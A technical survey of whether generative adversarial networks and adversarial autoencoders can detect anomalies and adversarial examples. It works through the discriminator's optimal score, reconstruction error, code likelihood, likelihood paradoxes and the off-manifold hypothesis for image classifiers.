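# Adversarial autoencoders and generative adversarial networks as tools for robustness: what has and has not been shown

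## How these networks work and what rejecting a sample means

Generative adversarial networks and adversarial autoencoders are neural networks that learn the statistical pattern of a collection of data, such as photographs or records of network traffic. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new samples that resemble the collection. An adversarial autoencoder (AAE) learns to compress each sample to a short code and to rebuild the sample from that code, and its training also makes the codes follow a probability distribution that the designer chooses. GANs date from 2014 and AAEs from 2015. Their inventors wanted to generate images and to learn from data with few labels, and researchers applied the networks to security later.

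These networks are of interest for security because an ordinary classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, cannot decline to answer. Given a picture of a tiger, a classifier of handwritten digits still returns a digit. Attackers can also make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that the classifier gets them wrong. A model of normal data seems to address both problems because it should give abnormal inputs unusual scores, which the system can use to reject them. Engineers can use the same method to remove bad samples from a training set. Whether abnormal inputs actually get unusual scores depends largely on what the training objectives reward.

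### Autoencoders and GANs

An autoencoder is two networks in a row. The encoder $f$ maps an input $x$ to a code $z = f(x)$ with far fewer numbers, and the decoder $g$ maps the code back to a full-size output $x' = g(z)$. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared or Euclidean distance between $x$ and $x'$. This requires no labels because the input is also the target. The code is small because, with enough room, the networks could copy every input, which would make them useless for telling inputs apart. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl, 2019) compresses the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers.

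Because its latent code is so small, the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in the training set, and it should therefore reconstruct familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. But the training objective doesn't penalize good reconstructions of unfamiliar inputs, so bad ones are only a side effect that users of the method hope for.

A GAN has no encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. The two networks share one objective and pull it in opposite directions:

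$$\min_G \max_D \; \Big( \operatorname*{mean}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}} \log D(x) \;+\; \operatorname*{mean}_{z \sim p_z} \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big) \Big)$$

The first term is high when $D$ scores real samples near 1, and the second is high when it scores generated samples near 0. Updates to $D$ push the sum up, and updates to $G$ push it down. $G$ affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that $D$ scores as real. In the paper's analogy, the generator is a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator is the police. In the ideal end state, generated samples are indistinguishable from real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which follows from a formula for the best possible discriminator.

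In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated small updates to $D$ and $G$. Early in training, when $D$ easily detects the fakes, the second term gives the generator almost no gradient to learn from, so they suggested training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. They also warned of "the Helvetica scenario", now better known as mode collapse, where the generator maps many different noise values to the same output and covers only part of the real data. A GAN used to screen inputs may then treat legitimate inputs from the neglected part as foreign.

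A plain GAN has two further limitations for a defender. It has no explicit formula for the probability of a sample, so a defender cannot directly compute how likely an input is. It also has no direct way to map an image back to a code, so a defender who wants a reconstruction has to search for the noise value whose output is closest to the input, as *Defense-GAN* (2018) does by gradient descent.

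### The adversarial autoencoder

The AAE borrows the discriminator and moves it. Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, kept an ordinary encoder and decoder and attached a discriminator to the codes. The designer first picks a distribution for the codes, the prior $p(z)$, for example a bell curve centred on zero. Encoding the whole training set produces a cloud of codes with a distribution of its own, the aggregated posterior:

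$$q(z) = \int q(z|x)\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\, dx$$

Training should make $q(z)$ match $p(z)$. It does so in two steps on every small batch of data, and *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018), a comparison of text generators, gives the objectives separately. The reconstruction step updates encoder $E$ and decoder $G$ to rebuild the inputs:

$$\max_{E,G} \; \mathbb{E}[\log p_G(x|z)], \quad z \text{ the code of } x$$

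If the decoder's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, this is the same as minimising squared reconstruction error. The regularization step then plays the GAN game in code space. First the discriminator learns to tell draws from the prior from codes that the encoder made. Then the encoder changes so that the discriminator takes its codes for draws from the prior:

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\log D(z)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D(E(x)))], \qquad \max_E \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(E(x))]$$

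In an AAE, the encoder also acts as the generator. The discriminator receives only codes, not images, which makes the task easier. Makhzani and colleagues mention matching a simple distribution in perhaps 20 dimensions, whereas a GAN has to match the data themselves in perhaps 1,000.

The variational autoencoder, which is older than the AAE, also ties its codes to a prior, but it uses a formula that requires the prior's exact mathematical form. The AAE needs only samples from the prior. When Makhzani and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits with a two-dimensional bell curve as the prior, the AAE's codes filled the space without holes, while the variational autoencoder left several holes that no digit mapped to. Holes are a problem for detection because an abnormal input whose code lands in one gets a high probability under the prior, even though no normal input maps there.

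The tradeoff is that AAE reconstructions are blurry. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2018), in *Flipped-Adversarial AutoEncoders*, put the GAN and AAE objectives in one notation and observed that AAE reconstructions of photographs are overly smooth. Even a normal input therefore has some reconstruction error, and a detector has to distinguish abnormal inputs despite it.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

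The word "adversarial" refers to a training game between two networks owned by the same engineer in "generative adversarial network" (GAN) and "adversarial autoencoder", but in "adversarial example" it refers to an input that someone built to deceive. "Adversarial training" usually means putting such inputs into a classifier's training data so that it learns to withstand them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this practical with a fast way to generate attacks. Makhzani and colleagues also use the term "adversarial training", but they mean the GAN game.

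Ian Goodfellow is an author of all three papers, so their overlapping vocabulary is unsurprising. He and his colleagues already address the confusion in the conference version of the GAN paper. They explain that adversarial examples come from optimising the input to a classifier and are not a way to train a generative model. They add that adversarial examples show that a network can confidently recognise a class in an input with none of the features a person would look for. A discriminator is also a classifier network, so it may have the same weakness.

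An AAE, then, does not meet a single attack during its training, and its name is no evidence of robustness. The naming gets worse with Alibi Detect's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, a component of an open-source library from the London company Seldon. This detector has no discriminator and no prior. It is an ordinary encoder and decoder that flags adversarial examples, hence the name. The underlying method comes from Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, who dropped reconstruction error from the objective altogether. They trained the autoencoder so that a fixed classifier $M$ gives the same class probabilities for the rebuilt input as for the original:

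$$\min \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x) \,\|\, M(x')\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The detector treats a new input as suspect when this divergence is large. The rebuilt images can look like noise to a person. Results with this detector are evidence about classifier-guided autoencoders, not about the AAE of 2015.

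### From a score to a rejection

A defender can read three signals off these models.

- The discriminator score $D(x)$ of a GAN. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, used the discriminator exactly as GAN training left it and treated a low score as a sign of attack.
- The reconstruction error $\|x - x'\|$, from an autoencoder, an AAE or a search through a GAN's generator. The choice of distance has consequences. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, a defence built on ordinary autoencoders, ran one detector that sums the pixel differences and another that uses Euclidean distance, because the latter reacts more to a few large changes.
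- The likelihood of the code under the prior, $p(f(x))$, which only models with a prior can supply.

Beggel and colleagues used two-number codes with a standard bell curve as the prior for each number, so a code's likelihood depends only on its distance from the centre. If the codes matched the prior exactly, rejecting the least likely 10% would mean rejecting every code more than about 2.15 units out. Beggel and colleagues point out that this likelihood is an imperfect signal on its own, because a tight cluster of anomalies can settle in a likely region while unusual but normal inputs sit at the edge, and because the encoder may never match the prior exactly.

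Using a score to reject inputs requires a threshold. Meng and Chen write a defence as a function that returns either one of the classes or the symbol $\bot$, for "reject". They set the threshold using only clean images, so that the detector wrongly rejects no more than a chosen small share of them. Beggel and colleagues set two thresholds on the training set, and rejected an input if its reconstruction error was above the 90th percentile or its code likelihood was below the 10th. About a tenth of the training images fail each test, so between 10% and 20% fail at least one. That rate is high for a system with mostly honest users, though it may be acceptable in a factory where a person inspects the rejected items.

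Santhanam and Grnarova suggested running any convenient attack on the classifier and using the average discriminator score of the resulting adversarial examples as the threshold. If those scores spread evenly around their average, the detector misses about half of the attacks used to set the threshold. They also offer a family of averages that moves the threshold closer to the highest attack score. A threshold set from clean data needs no guess about the attacker, and the share of clean samples it will reject is known beforehand, but it doesn't guarantee how many attacks it will catch.

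### What there is to reject

"Corrupted sample" covers several quite different things, and a method that handles one may be useless against another.

An anomalous sample differs markedly from the rest of the data, like a handwritten 2 in a set of zeros. A noisy sample is damaged by blur, sensor faults or something similar. Both can occur without an attacker. A mislabelled sample pairs an ordinary input with the wrong label, so a detector that examines only the input can't detect the error. A variant of the AAE could help, because Makhzani and colleagues gave its discriminator the label along with the code, though they did this to shape the codes and not to catch mistakes.

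Poisoning is a deliberate attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as an adversary inserting or modifying some of the training samples. In a backdoor attack, for example, the adversary adds a pattern to training samples and later shows the trained model the same pattern to trigger an error. Only some adversaries can also change the labels.

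Adversarial examples arrive after training, when the model is already in use. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that alters the predicted class $C$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x + \delta) \neq C(x)$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the measure of size. Common choices are the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean length of the change, and the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make by the chosen measure. Tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up across pixels. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, repeat the argument for a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. With thousands of pixels,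 $n$ is large enough for an invisible $\epsilon$ to have a large effect on the output. This is a problem for methods that rely on reconstruction error, which may barely register a change of that size.

Detection means flagging or rejecting an input without correcting it. Purification means changing the input to remove the attack and then classifying the result. Many defences do both, in different orders. Meng and Chen's defence rejects an input if any of its detectors flags it, then passes the remaining inputs through an autoencoder before classifying them. Vacanti and Van Looveren's system classifies the reconstructed version of a flagged input instead of rejecting it, and classifies all other inputs unchanged.

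Combining rejection with repair makes headline accuracy figures hard to interpret. Meng and Chen count the defence as correct on an adversarial example if it either rejects the example or classifies it correctly. The rule is sensible, but an accuracy of 99% could come almost entirely from rejecting examples or almost entirely from repairing them.

### Counting errors

Detection studies usually treat the bad sample as the positive case. The false positive rate is then the share of good samples that the detector rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of bad samples that it lets through. But Santhanam and Grnarova, in part of their argument, treat the real image as the positive case, which swaps the meanings of the two terms.

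Pushing the threshold one way lowers one error rate and raises the other, so neither means much alone. Balanced accuracy combines them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate}}{2}$$

Beggel and colleagues trained an adversarial autoencoder on pictures of T-shirts and tested whether it rejected pullovers. Balanced accuracy was 0.72 using reconstruction error alone, 0.73 using code likelihood alone, and 0.80 when either signal was enough to reject an image. A detector that rejects everything or nothing scores 0.5. The two signals evidently catch somewhat different pullovers. Even with both signals, a clean training set and no attacker, the error rates for T-shirts and pullovers averaged 20%.

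AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad samples caught against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad sample as more suspect than a random good one. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing signals, but it includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that reject half of all good samples.

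Neither measure accounts for how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.925, and that one input in a thousand is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks but also rejects 4,995 good inputs, so about 98% of its alarms are false. Pauling and colleagues note that a false alarm in an intrusion detection system can trigger a harmful response, such as deleting important data, and that many false alarms strain the system. An attacker may also provoke false alarms on purpose.

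### What the attacker knows

All of these rates depend on which bad samples the tester used. A fixed attack is one that the attacker makes without regard to the detector. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the detector and aims at it as well as at the classifier. If $s$ is the detector's suspicion score and $t$ its threshold, the adaptive attacker looks for a $\delta$ within the budget that satisfies two conditions at once:

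$$C(x+\delta) \neq C(x) \quad \text{and} \quad s(x+\delta) \leq t$$

Adding the second condition can only shrink the set of changes that work, so a detector that only rejects samples cannot make an attack easier. But a test with a fixed attack covers only the changes that attack produces, and the detector may catch all of those and still miss many others. The detectors described here are neural networks, so an attacker with full access can follow the gradient of $s$ just as they can follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call adaptive attacks the "de facto standard" for evaluating defences.

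Papers more often describe attackers as white-box, black-box or grey-box, but they define these terms differently. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including in adaptive attacks, "black-box" for one with little or no knowledge, and "gray-box" for anything in between. Meng and Chen assume throughout that the attacker knows the classifier completely, and call the attack "blackbox" if the attacker does not know the parameters of the defence. Vacanti and Van Looveren use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence. In their experiments, Meng and Chen's "blackbox" and Vacanti and Van Looveren's "grey-box" refer to the same kind of test, with attacks that target the classifier but not the detector.

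## What the scores can reveal in theory

### The off-manifold hypothesis

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. Nearly all points in that space look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, the recognisable images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, the data manifold, and moving along it changes features such as the pose or expression of a face. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that machine learning researchers use the word "manifold" without its rigorous mathematical meaning.

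A classifier trains only on points near the manifold, so its answers elsewhere are extrapolations. The off-manifold hypothesis is that adversarial attacks push an image a short way off the manifold, where the classifier's answers are arbitrary and often confident. If so, a model of the data should give adversarial examples low scores, and a defender could detect attacks without having seen one before. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) traces the hypothesis to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. It cites as support PixelDefend, a 2017 defence whose generative model placed adversarial examples in low-probability regions.

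For GANs, Santhanam and Grnarova split the argument into two claims. The first is that real samples all score close to 1, because training penalises the discriminator for scoring them low. The second is that an attack pushes the score well below 1. The first claim follows from the training objective if the discriminator has learned all of the data, but the second doesn't, so they support it with measured scores. They acknowledge that on toy data made of two separate clusters, an ordinary classifier was confident in regions that contained no data, and the discriminator, which is also a classifier, seemed to give high scores in empty regions too.

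### The discriminator measures a ratio

The GAN objective determines the best possible discriminator exactly. Let $p_g$ be the distribution of generated samples. The discriminator then maximises

$$\int \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x)) \,\big]\, dx$$

With no limit on the network's flexibility, $D$ can take its best value at each $x$ separately. At a single point the problem is to maximise $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$, with $a = p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $b = p_g(x)$. Setting the derivative $a/y - b/(1-y)$ to zero gives $y = a/(a+b)$, and so

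$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

This formula creates two problems for a defender. If the generator is perfect, $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$ and the score is ½ for every input that can occur, so the discriminator is useless as a detector. Where both densities are zero, the integrand is zero whatever $D$ outputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there. If the off-manifold hypothesis is right and the generator is good, adversarial examples lie in this region.

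Between these extremes, the score depends on how common an input is among real samples relative to generated ones, not on how common it is among real samples alone. Suppose real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator has learned a bell curve with the same mean but the wrong width. The test point $x = 4$ is a clear outlier, with a real density of about 0.000134. If the generator's standard deviation is 1.5, its density at 4 is about 0.0076, far above the real density, but if its standard deviation is 0.8, its density there is about 0.0000019, far below.

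| Generator's standard deviation | $D^*$ at 0, a typical point | $D^*$ at 4, an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (too wide) | 0.600 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 (perfect) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 (too narrow) | 0.444 | 0.986 |

Whether the same outlier is rejected or accepted depends on how the generator is flawed. With the narrow generator, the outlier scores even higher than the most typical point, so no threshold can reject the outlier and still accept that point. Mode collapse is a flaw of this kind, because it makes the generator too narrow.

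Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, object that the ½ result describes an idealised GAN. Real training uses a finite list of samples, and a generator with a continuous distribution can't match a list. They analyse the Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted number but may change by at most one unit per unit of distance. For training samples $x_i$, they prove that the best discriminator satisfies

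$$D^*(x) = \max_i \big( D^*(x_i) - \|x - x_i\| \big)$$

wherever the generator can produce $x$. The score now falls with distance from the training data, which is what a detector needs. Han and colleagues add that a flawed generator helps, because its failures, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, give the discriminator examples of abnormal inputs.

This is a good reason to expect discriminators to help with gross anomalies, but a much weaker one to expect them to help against small attacks. By the theorem, scores outside the generator's range and the training samples don't affect the objective, so the gap in the original GAN remains. The limit on the slope also means that an attack of size $\|\delta\|$ can lower the score by at most $\|\delta\|$, while an ordinary new photograph may easily lie farther than that from every training photograph. Even without an attacker, performance depends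 heavily on the detector's design. In Han and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, two existing GAN detectors had average AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.50, the latter no better than guessing.

One response is to deliberately train a generator that doesn't match the data distribution. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) adds a term to the GAN objective that pushes generated samples towards regions where a classifier should be undecided, while the usual GAN term keeps them close to the data. Ideally the samples form a shell around the data, and training on them teaches the classifier where the data end. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) tried this on two patches of a sphere's surface. After much tuning, the generator produced samples near the data, but they didn't cover the whole boundary, probably because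 the objective rewards samples for being near the boundary without requiring them to spread along all of it.

### What the prior leaves open

The designer of an adversarial autoencoder chooses the prior and can compute the likelihood of any code, but a high likelihood does not guarantee that the input resembles the data. Makhzani and colleagues match the prior to the aggregated posterior $q(z)$, which averages the codes over $p_{\text{data}}(x)$. An input that never occurs in the data has no weight in that average, so the encoder can map it to any code, including the most likely one, without affecting the match.

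Suppose, for example, that normal data are points on the horizontal axis of a plane, and that their positions follow a standard bell curve. The encoder keeps the horizontal coordinate and discards the vertical one, and the decoder puts the point back on the axis. This autoencoder meets both training criteria perfectly, because reconstruction error is zero and the codes follow the prior exactly. Yet the point (0, 100), which is far from the data, gets the code 0, the most likely one.

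Reconstruction error would detect that point, because the decoder returns (0, 0). The point (100, 0) has no reconstruction error but a very improbable code. Each signal detects a point that the other misses, which is consistent with the improvement Beggel and colleagues saw when they combined the two. They reason that likely codes should decode into normal images, so an abnormal image with a likely code should differ from its reconstruction.

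That reasoning works for anomalies that are far from every normal image, but an adversarial example is close to a normal image by construction. In the toy case, an attack that moves a point up by 0.1 leaves its code unchanged and adds only 0.01 to the squared error, so neither signal changes much.

Results with real encoders are also mixed. Beggel and colleagues report that Leveau and Joly, who first proposed AAEs for anomaly detection in 2017, found that training without labels did not separate normal and anomalous images into different clusters. Leveau and Joly suggested either supplying class labels or training a rejection class on random images. Beggel and colleagues did see separation with a plain bell-curve prior. Both results are compatible with the theory, which does not determine whether abnormal inputs get unlikely codes.

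When codes are long, a detector that rejects only low-density codes will accept a region that normal inputs almost never reach. With a standard bell-curve prior on 20 numbers, for example, typical codes lie about 4.5 units from the centre and practically none lie at the centre itself, yet the density at the centre is about 22,000 times that of a typical code.

### Reconstruction error and small changes

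Reconstruction error can fail both on inputs very far from the data and on inputs very close to it. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that the failure on distant inputs occurs in linear autoencoders, which have no nonlinearities. A fully trained linear autoencoder with a $d$-dimensional code finds the $d$-dimensional plane that best fits the data and reconstructs each input as the nearest point on that plane. An input already on the plane therefore comes back unchanged, with zero error, no matter how far it is from every training sample.

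For nonlinear autoencoders, the kind used in practice, Bouman and Heskes offer a constructed example and experiments rather than a general proof. If all normal points lie on a diagonal line, a simple network with ReLU activation, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, learns to copy points on that line, even far beyond the data. They found similar regions of near-perfect reconstruction in small networks trained on more complicated two-dimensional data, some of them in the gap between two clusters. A narrow code did not remove the problem, and they conclude from their experiments that measuring distance or density in code space does not always fix it.

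For adversarial examples the problem is the small size of the change. A budget of 8/255 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, is the most common choice for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If every pixel changes by the full amount, the mean squared size of the change is $(8/255)^2 \approx 0.00098$. Its effect on the reconstruction error depends on what the autoencoder already gets wrong. Let $r_i$ be the existing error at pixel $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the attack's change there, and suppose the rebuilt image stays the same. The new mean squared error is

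$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i + \delta_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2 + \frac{2}{n}\sum_i r_i\delta_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2$$

If the attack pattern is unrelated to the existing errors, the middle term is near zero and the total rises by at most 0.00098. A detector can reliably pick up that increase only if the errors on clean images differ from one another by less than about 0.001. AAE reconstructions of photographs are blurry, and blurring causes larger errors on images with more fine detail, so differences in detail between photographs are a serious obstacle to detection.

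The middle term can also be large, whether positive or negative. For a hypothetical image with an error of 0.01, an attack aligned with the existing errors could raise the error to 0.017. An attack aligned against them could lower it to 0.005, making the attacked image look more normal than the original. An attacker who ignores the autoencoder has no reason to produce either alignment, but one who knows the autoencoder can aim to lower the error.

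Budgets also differ between datasets. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on handwritten characters. This permits a mean squared error of up to 0.09, about 90 times as much as the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Handwritten characters also have plain backgrounds that are easy to reconstruct. A reconstruction detector that works on digits may therefore succeed because the attack is large, and its results are weak evidence of how well it would work on colour photographs.

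In *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) similarly conclude that attacks often escape the discriminator in ordinary GAN detectors and may hardly affect the reconstruction loss. They propose using the classifier's prediction to guide the reconstruction. If an attack makes the classifier label a 6 as a 7, their generator has to rebuild the image as a 7. The best 7 it can make will differ visibly from the attacked 6, so the error is large even though the attack is tiny. This avoids the arithmetic above, because the detector measures the mismatch between the image and its predicted class instead of the size of the attacker's change. The method requires a generator that can draw each class well, and it should help least where two classes look alike.

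### When foreign images look more likely

Neither a discriminator score nor a reconstruction error gives the probability density of an image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested models that do assign an explicit density to each image. Contrary to what most people expected, these models can assign higher density to images from a different dataset than to images like those they were trained on.

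They trained Glow, an invertible network that gives an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, whose classes include dogs, trucks and horses. Then they measured the density it gave to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. In bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density, CIFAR-10's own test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, that gap makes a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times as dense as a typical CIFAR-10 test image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density, averaging 1.833 bits for digits and 2.958 for clothing. Two other families of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, showed the same pattern. Averaging five Glow models did not remove it, and neither would stopping the training early. A model trained on house numbers, however, does not give CIFAR-10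 images a higher density than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result with an approximation. If two datasets have the same mean, the difference in average log density between the foreign data $q$ and the training data is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{ H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{\text{data}}) \big\}$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of the model's log density at the mean, and the $\Sigma$ terms are the covariances, which measure how much the pixels vary. For a simplified version of Glow, they show that the curvature is negative whatever the network's parameters, so data that vary less get a higher density. The house numbers in SVHN have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels, so SVHN, in their phrase, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also tested the account's prediction that greying an image, which moves all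 its pixels towards the middle value, would raise its likelihood. It did, and completely uniform images scored best, at 0.589 bits.

Later researchers disagree about the deeper cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises the main explanations. One involves the typical set, the region that holds nearly all of a distribution's probability. As with the 20-number codes, the densest points can lie outside it. Others attribute the problem to estimation error in the models, or to low-level features such as smoothness, which many datasets share and which dominate the likelihood. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) starts from the fact that these models never generate the foreign images to which they assign such high likelihoods. Simple images occupy a region of low dimension, so the density there can be very high while the total probability is almost zero.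 The paper's proposed detector uses an estimate of that local dimension alongside the likelihood, and it clearly outperformed likelihood alone. This result supports the geometric explanation but doesn't prove that it is complete.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other repairs, including likelihood ratios, corrections for image complexity and typicality tests, and argues that they all still reduce a model to one or a few numbers derived from its overall likelihood.

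Better models may not solve the problem. In one example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), gradually replacing a density model's learned covariance with a trivial one made the model worse but improved outlier detection at every step. The paper also finds that diffusion transformers, a much more modern kind of image generator, can "fail catastrophically" at outlier detection. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models mostly detect outliers better than fully trained ones. This is hard to reconcile with Nalisnick and colleagues, who found that images of house numbers scored higher than CIFAR-10 images throughout training, but both results are evidence against the idea that fitting the data more closely makes a model a better detector.

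It is less certain how far this carries over to GANs and AAEs. Nalisnick and colleagues left out GANs because evaluating a GAN's likelihood is an open problem. An AAE detector uses the likelihood of the code rather than the image, and the Glow experiments are slightly encouraging for that approach. Glow's density for an image is the code's likelihood multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches space around the image. The code's likelihood was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the stretching factor outweighed this difference. A Glow code also has as many numbers as the image, so an AAE with a short code could behave differently.

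### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

The case for these detectors also depends on the off-manifold hypothesis. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody knows exactly where their manifold is, so researchers have built datasets with known manifolds.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses points on high-dimensional spheres, where a point's distance from the centre determines its class. Its "manifold attack" changes a point step by step to increase the classifier's loss. After each step, it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, which keeps it valid data of the same class. The attack found errors, so a classifier can have adversarial examples that even a perfect model of the data should not reject.

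Stutz and colleagues made a more natural test from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known rules. They ran an ordinary attack and found that the valid letter nearest to each adversarial example was almost always the original image. The attack had moved the images nearly at right angles to the manifold of valid letters, so their distance from the manifold was about equal to the size of the attack. They found the same result for handwritten characters, using a cruder estimate of the manifold.

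This is strong evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. It also shows that they move no farther from it than the perturbation budget. A detector has to locate the manifold with an error smaller than that budget, and the errors of real generators and autoencoders may well be larger.

Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing an image's code instead of its pixels. They found them on every dataset, though these were harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes tended to be meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors that more training data would reduce. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* reports instead that its on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. Its attacks only approximate the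 manifold, so some of its examples may lie slightly off it. Either way, an attacker who expects an off-manifold detector can search for examples on or near the manifold instead.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) notes that defences built on the hypothesis have a poor record and that there is no real consensus about what causes adversarial examples. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that training lays the classifier's decision boundary close along the image manifold and then bends it gently around the training images, so a short step off the manifold is enough to cross the boundary. On this view the hypothesis is right, but adversarial examples are so close to the manifold that measuring their distance from it does not help to detect them.

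*GeoDetect* (2026) still supports the hypothesis, applying it to models that link images with text. Instead of pixels, it looks at embeddings, the lists of numbers these models use to represent images. Attacked images had embeddings with more weight in directions that clean images rarely use. Embeddings are more promising than pixels because an attack that barely changes the pixels must still change the model's internal representation enough to alter its output. But the choice of layer matters. Wang and colleagues found that features close to a classifier's output were less useful for detection, because by then the features of an attacked cat image that the classifier calls a dog have come to resemble those of a real dog.

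Salvatore and colleagues argue that the manifold hypothesis can't be the full explanation, because on-manifold adversarial examples exist. They study the set of all images that a classifier assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the classifier reaches that confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images spread out over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of one class cover roughly 10 by the same measure. A region that large comes close to every possible image, so a small change is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had class regions of lower dimension. Even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, and most images sampled from them looked like noise. The evidence for this relationship is a correlation,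 supported by a toy model in which the distance to a region shrinks as its dimension grows.

A GAN discriminator is a two-class network trained only on real and generated samples, which cover a tiny part of image space. Salvatore and colleagues did not study discriminators, but if the "real" class resembles the classes they measured, it contains vast numbers of unrecognizable images, and a small change to any image the discriminator correctly rejects can produce one of them.

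## Is detecting an attack easier than correcting it?

Discriminator scores, reconstruction errors and code likelihoods all have gaps in theory, but a defender could reply that better scores will come. The broader case for detection is that noticing an attack is easier than undoing it, so someone who cannot build a robust classifier may still build a robust detector. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, describes this as the common view among researchers, and proves that, for small changes to an input, detection's advantage is at most a factor of two in the size of the change if computing time is unlimited.

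### The case for detection alone

A robust CIFAR-10 classifier has to distinguish ten classes under attack, while a detector has to distinguish only two, attacked and unattacked images. The defender can also make as many attacked training examples as they like by running attacks on their own classifier.

A detector also doesn't have to recover the original input. Suppose an attacked image lies exactly halfway between a clean image of a cat and a clean image of a dog. Purification has to produce one of them, though the image doesn't show which is right, while a detector can reject the image without choosing. This is probably the best part of the argument, because it holds however good the purification method is.

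Adversarial training also changes a classifier's predictions on ordinary inputs. A separate detector does not change those predictions, but it wrongly rejects some inputs from honest users, at a rate the defender can set in advance. When a new attack appears, the defender can retrain the detector and keep using the same classifier.

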